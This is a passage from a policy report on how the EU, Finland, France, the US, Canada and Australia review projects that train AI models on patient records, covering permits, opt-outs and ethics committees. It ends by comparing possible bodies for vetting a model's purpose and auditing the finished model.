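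Expert guidance from TEHDAS2, a project that helps countries prepare for the European Health Data Space (EHDS), covers how health data access bodies should check an application against the permitted purposes and screen it for prohibited uses. The guidance is not legally binding.

### From the permit to the finished model

The access body has three months to decide on a complete application, and can take another three if the case is complex or it has too many applications. Data holders then have up to three months to supply the records, and the body can extend that deadline by three months. The body normally has two more months to make the records available to the team. The team could therefore wait eight months for its data, or fourteen with both extensions.

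The permit holder would then work in a secure processing environment, the EU's term for a secure data environment. Only people named in the permit can enter, and the environment must log what they do. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more. The environment must delete the health data within six months after the permit expires.

Researchers may download only non-personal data, and the access body must review what they want to take out. The rule on downloads does not mention trained models. If the admissions model has memorised patients' details, it probably contains personal data and must stay inside the secure environment. Each access body will need a way to test models for memorised details, such as the simulated attacks that some UK environments already run.

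The EU's publication rules go further than any in the UK. Access bodies must publish each application soon after it arrives. They must also publish each permit or refusal, with reasons, within 30 working days. Researchers must normally publish their results within 18 months of finishing. Under these rules, GPs could have learned about Foresight from the published application before anyone trained the model.

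The permit contains a detailed description of the project's purpose, and a team that wants to change its project must ask for an amendment. As with a UK data sharing agreement, a loosely worded description would let the team change what its model predicts without asking.

If researchers break the rules, the access body can stop the work, revoke the permit and bar them from the system for up to five years. Using data for a banned purpose, extracting personal data or trying to identify a patient can bring a fine of up to €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more. Other work outside the permit can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover. Each country decides whether these fines apply to public bodies, so a state university might face none.

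### Opting out

Under the European Union's regulation, anyone can opt out of the reuse of their health data at any time, without giving a reason, and can change their mind later. The right covers coded records, because the regulation treats them as personal data. In England, a coded dataset may still include people who have opted out if it counts as anonymous.

Opting out doesn't affect permits that an access body has already issued, which leaves a large gap. If someone opts out the day after the admissions team gets a ten-year permit, their records can stay in the team's data for all ten years, and perhaps longer if the body extends the permit. This helps keep results reproducible, which would be hard if the dataset kept shrinking. But the rules could have required teams to remove objectors' records before they start training.

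Countries may also pass laws that let public bodies, or organisations working for them, use the records of people who have opted out. The use must be for public health, policymaking, official statistics or important research, and is allowed only if the body or organisation cannot get the data another way in time. A data holder that no longer needs to identify the people in its records does not have to keep identifiers just to honour opt-outs.

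Many people would probably like more choice over who uses their health data. In a survey for Finland's permit authority and health ministry, about 80% of respondents supported the reuse of health data, and about 85% thought people should have the right to decide who may use their data, for example for commercial purposes, according to Demokraatti's *Kysely* (2026). The EU rules do not require countries to offer a separate opt-out for companies, so a patient who is happy to share data with a university but not a drug company may have to accept both or refuse both.

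### What the access body leaves to others

An access body examines the plan for a model much more closely than the model itself:

| Question | What the access body does | Who else may examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the purpose allowed? | Decides | An ethics committee, where national law requires one |
| Does the team need these records? | Decides | The data protection authority, if it investigates |
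| Does the prediction target fit the purpose? | May ask, under the test of adequate data | The developer, if the AI Act's high-risk rules apply |
| Does the project comply with data protection law? | Checks the team's legal basis | The data protection authority, which enforces the law |
| Is the model accurate and safe for patients? | Nothing | Medical device assessors, and authorities under the AI Act |
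| Does the finished model contain personal data? | Reviews the download | The data protection authority, after a complaint or leak |

EU law does not require an ethics review for every application, but a country may require one and may make an ethics committee part of its access body. Where a country requires no review, officials will judge the project without one.

Data protection authorities keep their own powers and also enforce the opt-out. The research team is the data controller for its work in the secure environment, and the access body is its processor. The body therefore supervises the same researchers it processes data for. To limit such conflicts, countries must separate a body's functions, for example by having different staff assess applications and run the environment.

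### The AI Act's research exemption

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into use, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The admissions team could therefore train its model on old records and test it on others without following the Act, but it would still need a permit and have to obey data protection law. The exemption would no longer apply once GPs started using the scores to decide whom to call.

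At that point the model would probably count as high-risk. The Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and EU device law requires one for most software that informs treatment decisions. The developer must then show that its training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Stating those assumptions is very close to asking whether past admissions are a fair measure of need.

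As with the UK's device rules, that gives a company more reason to choose its data carefully than it gives an academic team with no product in mind. There is still a good case for the exemption, because researchers abandon most models, and holding each one to product standards would cost a lot without protecting any patients.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. The EU's Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement on revised AI rules on 7 May 2026, according to Mondaq.

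The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI were written with chatbots in mind and probably would not cover a model like Foresight, even though it is general-purpose within medicine. Commission guidelines from 2025 set a rough threshold of 10²³ calculations in training and also require that the model can generate language, images or video. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. With 243 million parameters and about 10 billion events, one pass through Foresight's data would take roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations, almost 7,000 times below the threshold.

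### Finland's central permit authority

Finland has the closest thing to a working trial of the EU system. A 2019 law made a national authority, Findata, responsible for permits when researchers wanted data from more than one public organisation, from private care providers or from the national patient record service. In *Secondary Use of Health Data* (2024), Vilpponen, Piirainen and colleagues, two of whom worked at Findata, present this central structure as a way to encourage reuse.

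In 2024 Findata received 316 applications and made 340 decisions, according to *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), a summary by Quantify Research, a company that often applies for data. The median decision took 82 days and the fastest took 10. Findata granted 114 new permits and made 183 decisions on amendments to existing ones and 22 on requests for statistics. Even if the remaining 21 decisions were all refusals, Findata refused no more than about one in six applications for a new permit.

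Researchers often change their plans, which leads to many amendments. An access body that examined purpose closely would therefore spend much of its time on projects it had already approved.

A project that draws on several Finnish registers can receive several bills. Findata charges for its decisions under its own price list, and applicants must arrange and pay for a secure environment, according to *Data access authorisations* by Fimea, the Finnish Medicines Agency. Fimea also charges by the hour for extracting its own data. Kela, the national social insurance institution, sets its prices separately from Findata's and lists €1,000 for a new Kela research permit in 2026, or €150 for a thesis (Kela, 2025).

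Researchers complained that the system was slow and expensive, and parliament loosened the rules. Since 1 May 2026, applicants who want data from several public organisations can apply either to Findata or to each organisation separately, according to *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use* by the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius. Findata can also allow work in a secure environment abroad after assessing the risks. The system stopped covering clinical trials and device studies in January. Ethics and regulatory reviewers now decide whether those studies need register data, according to Fimea's *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use* (2025).

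Under the reform, researchers rather than Findata are now responsible for making sure that the results they take out are anonymous. That may be reasonable for a table of averages, but a team that wants to export its model has an interest in concluding that it is anonymous. From 2029 the EU rules require the access body to review downloads, so Finland will probably have to take this job back from researchers.

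The EU's list of permitted purposes is also broader than Finland's. Suomi.fi, the Finnish government's service website, lists scientific research, statistics, official planning and training materials as uses for which Findata can permit access to coded records. The EU list includes developing products and services as a form of research.

### France separates purpose from data protection

France gives the two judgements to different bodies. Projects that need full review go through the Health Data Hub, a public body that provides access to health data. A scientific and ethics committee, CESREES, then gives an opinion on the project's purpose and methods. It considers whether the project serves the public interest, whether it needs personal data, and whether those data are relevant to its aim.

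France's data protection authority, the CNIL, decides whether to authorise the project. It has two months, which it can extend by another two. If it misses the deadline and the committee's opinion was expressly favourable, the applicant can treat the project as authorised. The committee's advice can therefore carry more weight than advice from England's Advisory Group for Data.

In principle, this arrangement is better for a purpose audit than Finland's. The committee is supposed to ask whether the data suit the aim, and its members include scientists who could recognise a bad prediction target. But they work from a written protocol and may not know that a particular hospital records admissions in an unusual way.

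Many projects never go to the committee because the CNIL publishes standard procedures, called reference methodologies, for common types of research. A team that reuses existing hospital records may be able to follow one of these, MR-004. To do so, the team declares that it complies, assesses the privacy risks, informs patients and lists the project in a public directory. If the admissions team qualified, nobody outside it would have to judge the project's purpose before training.

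This saves the CNIL from reviewing hundreds of ordinary studies. But the standard procedures sort projects mainly by the type of data and the safeguards, so a predictive model can qualify as easily as a descriptive study. Public debate about the Health Data Hub has also focused on security, especially its use of Microsoft to host data. When the CNIL authorised one of the Hub's large collections in December 2023, it regretted that no suitable provider could protect the data from foreign laws.

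### Criticisms of the EU system

Critics think the permitted purposes are so broad that almost any medical AI project could qualify. That is largely true of the list itself, since an algorithm only has to be part of research that contributes to health or care. Defenders can point to the other tests, especially the requirement that the data be necessary, and to the bans on insurance and marketing uses. These safeguards should work reasonably well for a model with one prediction target, but they are much weaker for a general model like Foresight.

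Capacity is a more immediate problem. Findata's median of 82 days is close to the EU's three-month limit, and Finland has only about 5.6 million people. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* (Brück, Sanmark and colleagues, 2024) used permits from Finnish university hospitals (2014–2023) and Findata (2020–2023) to compare the number of studies approved before and after data protection reforms, and drew a warning for the EHDS. The pandemic began in the same year as Findata's permits, so such a comparison cannot easily separate the law's effects from those of COVID-19.

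The regulation offers access bodies some relief by letting them charge fees and give some types of applicant priority. Countries can also let trusted data holders, such as a large hospital with its own secure environment, assess applications to use their data. The access body still decides, but it has only two months to do so after receiving the holder's assessment. An overworked body may simply accept the assessment, which would return much of the judgement to the holder.

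Rules will also still differ between countries. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical research organisations, notes that member states may set stricter conditions for genetic, molecular, wellness and biobank data. It also complains that some institutions block lawful research because they misunderstand data protection law. A team that wants records from three countries can submit one application, but each access body makes its own decision, and one may require an ethics review that the other two do not. The bodies may recognise one another's permits but don't have to.

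The usual defence of differences between countries is fair for genetic data. It holds that countries disagree about medical ethics for good reasons, and that common forms and the new board will remove the pointless differences. But it is harder to see why a patient in one country should have an ethics committee consider an admissions model when a patient across the border does not.

The data protection rules behind the system may change before it starts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and other laws, according to Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, warned that changes to the definitions of personal data and scientific research could harm the EHDS. For instance, the opt-out might no longer cover coded records if they stopped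 being personal data for the researchers who receive them.

A compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, the Council's negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the current definition of personal data. The Council still has to agree on the final law with the European Parliament.

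## How do the United States, Canada and Australia review such research?

In the United States, a university could train the admissions model on hospital records without any ethics committee discussing whether it should. In Canada, a committee would normally review the same project, while in Australia the institution would largely decide whether one does. None of the three countries has a general equivalent of the EU's permits for health data.

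| | United States | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Institutional review board (IRB) | Research ethics board (REB) | Human research ethics committee (HREC) |
| Coded records, if researchers cannot get the key | Usually no review | Review, but no consent needed | The institution may exempt the project |
| Identifiable records without consent | A board can waive patients' permission | A board can allow it on six conditions | A committee can waive consent on nine conditions |
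| Who releases the records | The hospital or a data repository | The custodian, under provincial law | Each state or national custodian |

### What an American ethics board may consider

In the United States, institutional review boards review research on people, usually for a university or hospital. They follow federal regulations known as the Common Rule, which appear in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The regulations cover research that a federal agency conducts or pays for, so a company that trains a model with its own money may fall outside them. Separate rules apply if the company later tests the model as a medical device.

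A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. Members must be satisfied that subjects are selected fairly, given the purpose of the research. Under this test, a member could ask whether the admissions team's records leave out people who live far from a hospital.

The board then weighs the risks to subjects against the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Under the regulations, those risks should not include the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

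This limit is sensible because, without it, a board could block a study of gun deaths or welfare payments because its members disliked the policies the findings might support. A predictive model is a harder case, because it is closer to a tool than a finding. The board can treat it as a research risk if the admissions model misses a sick patient while doctors are trying it out in a study, but the same kind of miss after clinics adopt the model looks much more like a long-range effect, which the board is supposed to leave out.

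Boards also see little of a records study after approving it. Annual review generally stops once only data analysis remains, unless the board decides otherwise, and data analysis is nearly all of the admissions team's project. The team must still report proposed changes, but, as in the UK, it has to recognise that a new prediction target counts as a change.

### When a patient is not a "human subject"

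Many records studies need no review under the Common Rule, because it applies only to research with human subjects. The rule defines a human subject as a living person with whom researchers interact or whose identifiable private information they use. This excludes patients who have died and patients whose identity the researchers cannot "readily" ascertain.

Under HHS guidance, research on coded records normally involves no human subjects if a hospital supplies the records and signs an agreement never to give the researchers the key while the patients are alive. No ethics board has to review the agreement. HHS recommends that researchers not decide for themselves whether their projects involve human subjects, but an institution can give that decision to an official instead of a board.

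Under the guidance, a hospital analyst who only supplies the coded file is not involved in the research. But if the analyst, who could identify the patients, also helps to interpret the results or co-writes the paper, HHS treats that work as human subjects research. As a side effect, the admissions team has a reason to avoid collaborating with the analyst, even though the analyst is the person most likely to know, for example, that one clinic records its admissions differently.

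Some research on identifiable records is exempt too. One exemption covers researchers who see the names but don't record them, never contact the patients and don't try to re-identify them. Another covers the analysis of identifiable health information when federal privacy law already regulates that use. This goes further than the UK's exemption for anonymous data, although privacy law may still require a narrower check by a board.

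### Privacy law and hospital contracts

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a privacy law that covers most American hospitals, doctors and health insurers. It offers two ways to de-identify records. A hospital can remove 18 listed types of identifier, including names, full postcodes and exact dates, provided it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Or an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA places no further limits on records that meet either standard.

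The admissions model needs data on the time between events. A hospital can supply what is called a limited data set, which keeps real dates but leaves out names and other direct identifiers, if the researchers sign an agreement on its use. For fully identifiable records, the team needs each patient's authorisation or a waiver from an ethics board or a privacy board. To grant a waiver, the board must find that the privacy risk is minimal and that the research would be impracticable without the waiver. None of these routes requires anyone to check whether past admissions are a good measure of need.

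The contract between a hospital and a developer may be the main control on a project. The University of Chicago's hospital gave Google the records of adult patients treated between 2009 and 2016, for research on predicting events such as readmissions. The records had no names but included dates and free-text notes, and the contract barred Google from trying to identify anyone. A former patient, Matt Dinerstein, sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify patients by combining the records with its own location data. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2023 because he had not shown that Google had identified him or that he faced a real risk of harm. No court decided, in this case or in the British claim over the Royal Free's records, whether the company needed so much data.

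Some large collections also have a data access committee. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, these committees compare each proposed use of genomic data with what the participants agreed to. If participants agreed only to research on diabetes, a committee should refuse a study of schizophrenia. The committees check the purpose of the research, but not the prediction target.

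### MIMIC: vetting the researcher

MIMIC is one of the most widely used hospital datasets in AI research. Its current main version covers more than 300,000 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital's ethics board approved its creation and waived the requirement for patient consent. The team that built it removed identifiers and shifted all of each patient's dates by the same random amount, which preserves the time between events.

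Researchers get access to MIMIC through PhysioNet, a website run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They prove who they are, give a reference, complete a course on research with human data and sign a data use agreement, promising not to identify anyone, not to share the records and to use them only for lawful scientific research. PhysioNet approves the person once and does not require a new review for each model, so a researcher could use MIMIC to predict deaths this month and insurance costs the next.

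The uses of such data can be hard to foresee. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, used 2,400 MIMIC cases of acute abdominal illness to build and test an AI agent that decides which examinations to request, then makes a diagnosis. After each practice case, the agent wrote down reusable lessons. When the researchers applied the lessons from 2,000 Boston cases to patients at a military hospital in China, the agent was about 5 percentage points more accurate than it was without them. The researchers ran the language models on local computers to protect patients' privacy. But it is unclear how an agreement written to control copies of records applies to lessons that software has drawn from them.

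Open access has a large advantage over project-by-project approval because thousands of people know the data. When someone reports a surprisingly accurate model, others can test it on the same records and find out whether it relied on a quirk of hospital coding. These tests can partly replace a purpose audit, but they happen only after training and only for models that interest other researchers.

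### NIH's limits on generative models

NIH tightened its rules on trained models in March 2025. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) applies to human genomic data, and the health data that accompany them, that researchers can get only after NIH approves their request. NIH now treats a generative model developed from these data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Approved researchers may still train one if NIH has approved that use, but they:

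- may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval
- may not keep the model when the project closes
- may not paste the data into public AI tools

The second rule requires researchers to delete the model when they delete the records. This closes a gap that worries UK Biobank, but it makes the work hard for other scientists to check or reuse. Researchers can postpone the deletion by renewing an expiring project.

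Two months later, NIH asked for ideas on preventing leaks and described the restrictions as a temporary pause (NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025)). It promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share models. In December 2025 it proposed a broader policy on controlled access, which would cover personal health data as well as genomic data from the research it funds. Repositories holding such data would have to review requests and verify who was asking before granting access (NIH, 2025). The draft sets no terms for releasing a trained model.

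The consultation closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH has published the responses in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). AMIA (2026), the American association for health informatics, urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments. By early December 2026, NIH appeared to have issued neither a final policy nor the promised guidance on models, so the temporary limits had lasted more than twenty months.

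They would not affect the admissions team unless it added genomic data from NIH. They also deal with leaks rather than purpose.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Researchers at Stanford University set up a review in 2020 to cover what the Common Rule leaves out. They attached it to grants because many AI projects never go to an ethics board but nearly all need funding, as the founders explain in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. Applicants to a participating programme write a statement about how their project could harm society or particular groups, and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines comments on the statement and may ask for changes. The university releases the grant only after the researchers complete the process.

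In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and asked 16 teams for further discussion. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, then surveyed and interviewed the applicants. All 26 who answered the survey were willing to use the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. The Stanford Daily puts the figure at 67% among the 16 teams asked to revise their plans. That percentage presumably covers only those who answered, since 67% of 16 is not a whole number.

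These results suggest that researchers will tolerate such a review, but they are weak evidence that it prevents harm. The sample was small, the review's founders evaluated it themselves, and applicants who hoped for another grant may have answered more positively than they felt. The study also had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the finished models differed from those of similar projects that had no review.

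By November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation by the scholars who run the review. The submission reports that the most common risks in HAI projects were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). Loss of privacy, the main subject of most health-data reviews, came up in 45%. The projects covered AI in general, so the percentages for health models alone could be quite different.

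One team wanted to build a tool to diagnose certain cancers. The discussion covered whether insurers might use it to deny claims, and whether the model would learn from existing racial and economic differences in cancer treatment. The second concern closely resembles the problem with the admissions target. In another case, researchers developing software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel found their first safeguards too weak. The researchers consulted government and industry, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and came back for more help.

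The panel works from the researchers' own description, so it could easily miss a flaw that shows up only in the records. If, after discussion, it still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, it tells the funder. A team funded from elsewhere can avoid the review.

The Stanford group wants the National Science Foundation to ask every applicant to describe possible harms in the section that already covers benefits to society. It suggests adding one or two reviewers to existing panels, which would probably take less time than setting up a separate process. For a health model, one of those reviewers would need to know how hospitals record the data.

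### Canada sends coded records to a board

Canada's three federal research funders publish a joint ethics policy, the *Tri-Council Policy Statement*, which institutions must follow to receive funding from them. The 2022 edition exempts research that relies only on anonymous information from ethics review, much as the UK does, but it defines the term far more narrowly. Anonymous information never had identifiers attached, like the answers to an unsigned questionnaire. Clinicians write hospital records with names on them, so removing the names later does not make the records anonymous under this definition.

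The admissions team would therefore need a research ethics board's review even if it received only coded records. It would not need patients' consent if it could persuade the board that the records were non-identifiable to the team, for instance because the hospital kept the key. The board would also have to approve linking hospital and GP records. Under American guidance, the project might not need review at all if the hospital kept the key.

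If the team needs identifiable records without consent, it must satisfy the board that:

- the identifiable information is essential to the research
- using it is unlikely to harm the people it describes
- the team will protect their privacy
- the team will respect any wishes they have already expressed
- asking for consent is impossible or impracticable
- the team has any other permission it needs

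The board also reviews the ethical implications of a study's design and methods, which gives it good grounds to question a model's prediction target, though boards may not do so. The policy does not cover quality improvement, or companies that work without the funders' money and without a partner institution bound by the policy.

Under the Canadian policy, if research is likely to affect the welfare of a First Nations, Inuit or Métis community to which participants belong, researchers must seek to engage with that community. A model that gave low scores to people in remote northern communities would be an obvious example. Other groups with poor access to hospitals have no equivalent right.

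Custodians make a separate decision under provincial law. In Ontario, a hospital may give researchers identifiable records without consent only if they submit a research plan, a board approves it and they sign an agreement with the hospital. The board must consider the public interest in both the research and privacy. A team that wants records from Ontario and Alberta must follow both provinces' privacy laws, and a custodian in either province can still refuse.

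### Australia lets institutions decide

Australian institutions follow the *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research*, which the National Health and Medical Research Council publishes with the Australian Research Council and Universities Australia. An institution may exempt a project from ethics review if the researchers receive the data with all personal identifiers already removed. The researchers must also agree not to re-identify anyone, to guard against others doing so, and not to share data in a way that increases the risk. The exemption is optional, so one university could send the admissions model to a committee while another exempted it.

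In Australia, research that uses identifiable health records without consent needs a waiver from a human research ethics committee. Several of the nine conditions for a waiver resemble Canada's, but two are unusual. The committee must have no reason to think that patients would have refused if asked, and it must consider whether commercial use of the data would deprive them of money they were entitled to. An institution that relies on waivers has to publish summaries of those projects, which gives outsiders some chance to object. Where national privacy law applies, the committee must usually find that the public interest in the research substantially outweighs the public interest in privacy.

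Data custodians have a lot of power in Australia because the states and the national government each hold some of the health records. A study that links hospital admissions with GP services or prescriptions may need approval from several custodians. Specialist units usually link the records and keep names separate from diagnoses, as in the Cardiff study of genetic testing. Each custodian can ask why the team wants its records, but it may know little about the flaws in the other custodians' records.

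A dispute over X-rays in Australia shows that de-identification can allow a company to train commercial AI on patient data without consent. Between 2020 and 2022, I-MED, the country's largest radiology provider, gave scans and reports to Annalise.ai, which trained diagnostic AI on them. Patients had not been asked, and many learned of it from press reports in 2024. The Australian privacy regulator closed its inquiries in 2025, satisfied that I-MED had de-identified the data well enough that they were no longer personal information, although a small number of identifying details remained. This resolved the privacy law question, but not whether patients should have had a say or whether the scans suited the product.

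### The people in the data and the people the model affects

Developers can use a general-purpose model on patients whom its original reviewers never considered. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes developers combining brain recordings from old clinical studies with commercial data to train models with open-ended uses. One such model, BrainWave, needed only five examples to be adapted to detect early Alzheimer's disease. A developer who needs so few records for a new use has little reason to return to the committee or custodian that approved the use of the thousands of original records.

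American boards could consider risks to somewhat more people than they do. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards identify and try to minimise research risks to people who are not subjects. That would help a patient whose doctor uses the admissions model during a study, but it would do less for patients who encounter the model years after the research ends.

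Suppose a hospital in Ohio buys a model trained on de-identified records from Boston. A woman in Ohio gets a low score because she has rarely been able to reach a hospital, so nobody calls her. The privacy checks in Boston could not have protected her, because her record was not in the training data.

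## Which body should vet the purpose, and which should audit the model?

No reviewer in Boston had the job of thinking about the woman in Ohio. Several kinds of body could take on that job, from an ethics committee to a commercial auditor. Each would have to judge a project's purpose before training, test the finished model, or do both.

### What makes a good reviewer

Six criteria help in comparing them:

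- **Independence:** does the reviewer lose money, data or goodwill by refusing?
- **Technical skill:** can it recognise a bad prediction target or test a trained model?
- **Legal power:** can it stop the work, or only advise?
- **Speed:** how much time does it add?
- **Public legitimacy:** would patients accept its decision, even if they disliked it?
- **Sight of the whole project:** does it see the records, the code and the planned use, or only a description of them?

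Satisfying all six at once is hard. For example, a hospital's own analyst knows the records well but works for the hospital that wants the model, while an outsider has no loyalty to the hospital but knows much less about its records.

The criteria also matter to different degrees for vetting the purpose and auditing the model. Whoever vets the purpose needs legitimacy and the power to refuse, because questions such as whether GPs should call some patients before others are partly about values. Competence probably matters more than lay membership when auditing the model, since whether a model file reveals someone's diagnosis is a technical question.

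### What the public has said

Ipsos' *Understanding how the public feel decisions should be made* describes four online workshops on access to health data for AI research, held with the same 47 people over three weeks. The workshops addressed a similar question. Participants compared letting someone decide on their behalf, deciding as part of a larger group, and deciding for themselves, and they often suggested a combination. This somewhat weakens the case for a single all-powerful reviewer, although a sample of 47 can't show how common the preference is.

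Citizens' juries, which hear from experts for several days before voting, have also considered health data. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records for Research* (2018), by Mary Tully and colleagues, reports on two juries with 34 people chosen to resemble England's population. At the end, 33 supported using patient records for research, and 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out. The juries considered research in general rather than AI.

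Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. Mark Say's *Most people support sharing health data for AI* reports a Health Foundation survey of more than 7,000 UK adults, in which 75% supported sharing some of their health data to develop AI for the NHS. Fewer supported sharing data on medicines (58%) or long-term illnesses (57%), both of which the admissions model needs. In focus groups, NDORMS, a medical department at Oxford University, found that support depended on clear public benefit, strong safeguards and meaningful consent.

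The National Commission's main public exercise was about AI in patient care. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found broad support for it, provided the tools are accurate and people oversee them. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that the workshops involved 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Participants generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They ranked safety above speed and accepted lighter rules for low-risk uses.

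*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* reports that one of the five principles from the workshops was that AI should not lead to worse care for any group. An admissions model that misses people who live far from a hospital would break that principle, even if it were accurate on average.

HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's call for evidence doubted that current regulation is sufficient for safety and performance standards. The figure for data governance and privacy was 61%. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) records 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. Respondents chose to take part and could skip any question, so they are not a sample of the public.

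The answers also varied widely by type of respondent. 82% of patients and members of the public thought the current framework insufficient on data governance and privacy, compared with 37% of industry respondents. More replies from companies would have lowered the overall figure.

These studies are useful evidence of what people expect of AI, but much weaker evidence of which institution they prefer, because none asked people to choose between an ethics committee, a custodian, a regulator and an auditor.

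### How long approval takes

Researchers complain mainly about delay. *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (Sudlow, 2024), a review commissioned by senior health and statistics officials, reports that access through NHS England "often takes many months or even years". Sudlow attributes this partly to custodians interpreting the same complicated laws differently. She writes that people die because access to data is blocked or delayed, but her executive summary doesn't estimate how many.

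Sudlow had first-hand experience of these delays and an interest in shortening them. She directed the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre until August 2024, according to HDR UK's *The Sudlow Review*. That centre led the consortium whose board approved Foresight.

Two studies cited in a paper on sharing education data (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026, *ReLEAF*) give more precise figures. Macnair and colleagues (2021) reported access times of 8 to 15 months at three UK health-data providers. Forster and colleagues (2025) found that researchers working across Europe could expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data.

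Official decision times look much shorter. UK ethics committees have 30 days to give an initial outcome, and Finland's permit authority took a median of 82 days to decide in 2024. But these times cover only the decision, and researchers still have to get the data before they can train a model.

In the European figures, half the wait comes after approval, so abolishing the review of purpose would still leave researchers waiting about six months. A two-week purpose audit would lengthen a twelve-month wait by roughly 4%, or not at all if the custodian ran it alongside its other checks. Delay is a good argument against making several bodies review a project one after another, but a weaker one against adding a question to the review.

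### Ethics committees with AI expertise

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants ethics committees to have better training and to review high-risk AI projects at several stages. The HRA promises the training in its AI plan. A more ambitious version would give every committee access to a professional model evaluator and end the exemption for anonymous data when a project aims to build a model that will affect patients' care.

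Having research ethics committees vet the purpose would require fewer new bodies and procedures than any other design. The committees already exist, they include lay members, and an unfavourable opinion from them blocks HRA approval. They would also lose no fees or data by refusing a project.

Finding people to do this work could be hard, because committee members are volunteers with thousands of studies to review each year, and good evaluators of clinical models are scarce. But most of those studies don't train a model, so the load may be smaller than it looks. If 200 of them did, and a specialist spent a day on each, the work would take about one full-time post for the whole country. Committees may already consult specialist referees, so they could share a small paid pool.

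Ethics committees are much better placed to question a purpose than to audit a model. Even with the referees, the committee would not have direct access to the records. A referee might ask how admissions compare between two districts, but someone at the custodian would have to count them. A committee of volunteers also couldn't run simulated attacks on a finished model.

### A single national gateway

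The custodian can do the counting because it holds the records. Sudlow recommended a national health data service for England, with one system for access to datasets held across the country, starting with GP data. The government has since created the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) but has not yet decided who will approve projects there.

A gateway with real authority would have most of what a purpose audit needs: the records, analysts who know the flaws in the data, a contract to enforce and the power to refuse. It would also see the whole project. When a team asks one custodian for hospital data and another for prescriptions, both may miss what the combination makes possible.

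A single gateway would also have incentives to approve requests. Sudlow wants to reward custodians for "rapid, efficient and secure access" to data, which would add to the pressure that fees already create. If the gateway made a mistake, no other custodian would catch it.

It would help if a refusal in three weeks earned the same reward as an approval in that time. The gateway could also make more of its work public. When Sudlow's review came out, one expert told the Science Media Centre that the Five Safes needed a sixth, the "safe protocol", which would require every approved protocol and analysis plan to be made public as a condition of access.

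Outsiders could then see which target the admissions team had chosen. This would make a lenient gateway easier to spot, but it would not remove the gateway's conflict of interest.

### A licence to train

Neither an ethics committee nor a gateway has much power over a hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records and calls the work service improvement. A law that required a licence for training could cover hospitals, universities and companies, with fines for anyone who ignored it.

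In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that developers should have to justify high-risk AI systems in advance to get a licence, so that regulators don't have to wait for harm and then prove it. For health data, the EU's health data access bodies will come closest to this from 2029, although they will license the use of records rather than training as such. In the UK, by contrast, the National Commission recommends staged authorisation that begins when a hospital starts using a model.

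Licensing model training is difficult because training is easy to do and hard to detect. A simple admissions model can train on an ordinary laptop, and a large hospital might build dozens of them. A regulator that licensed every one would soon have its own backlog. Exempting small models would leave some of the most important ones unlicensed. A formula with fifty numbers can determine which of 400,000 people get a call from their GP, whereas Foresight, a far larger model, has never left its secure environment.

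A regulator could set the threshold by use instead of size, and require a licence only for models meant to select or rank patients for care. That would fit the view in the Health Foundation's workshops that riskier uses deserve stricter rules. The rule would still depend on developers declaring the use before training, and a university team may not know whether anyone will use its model.

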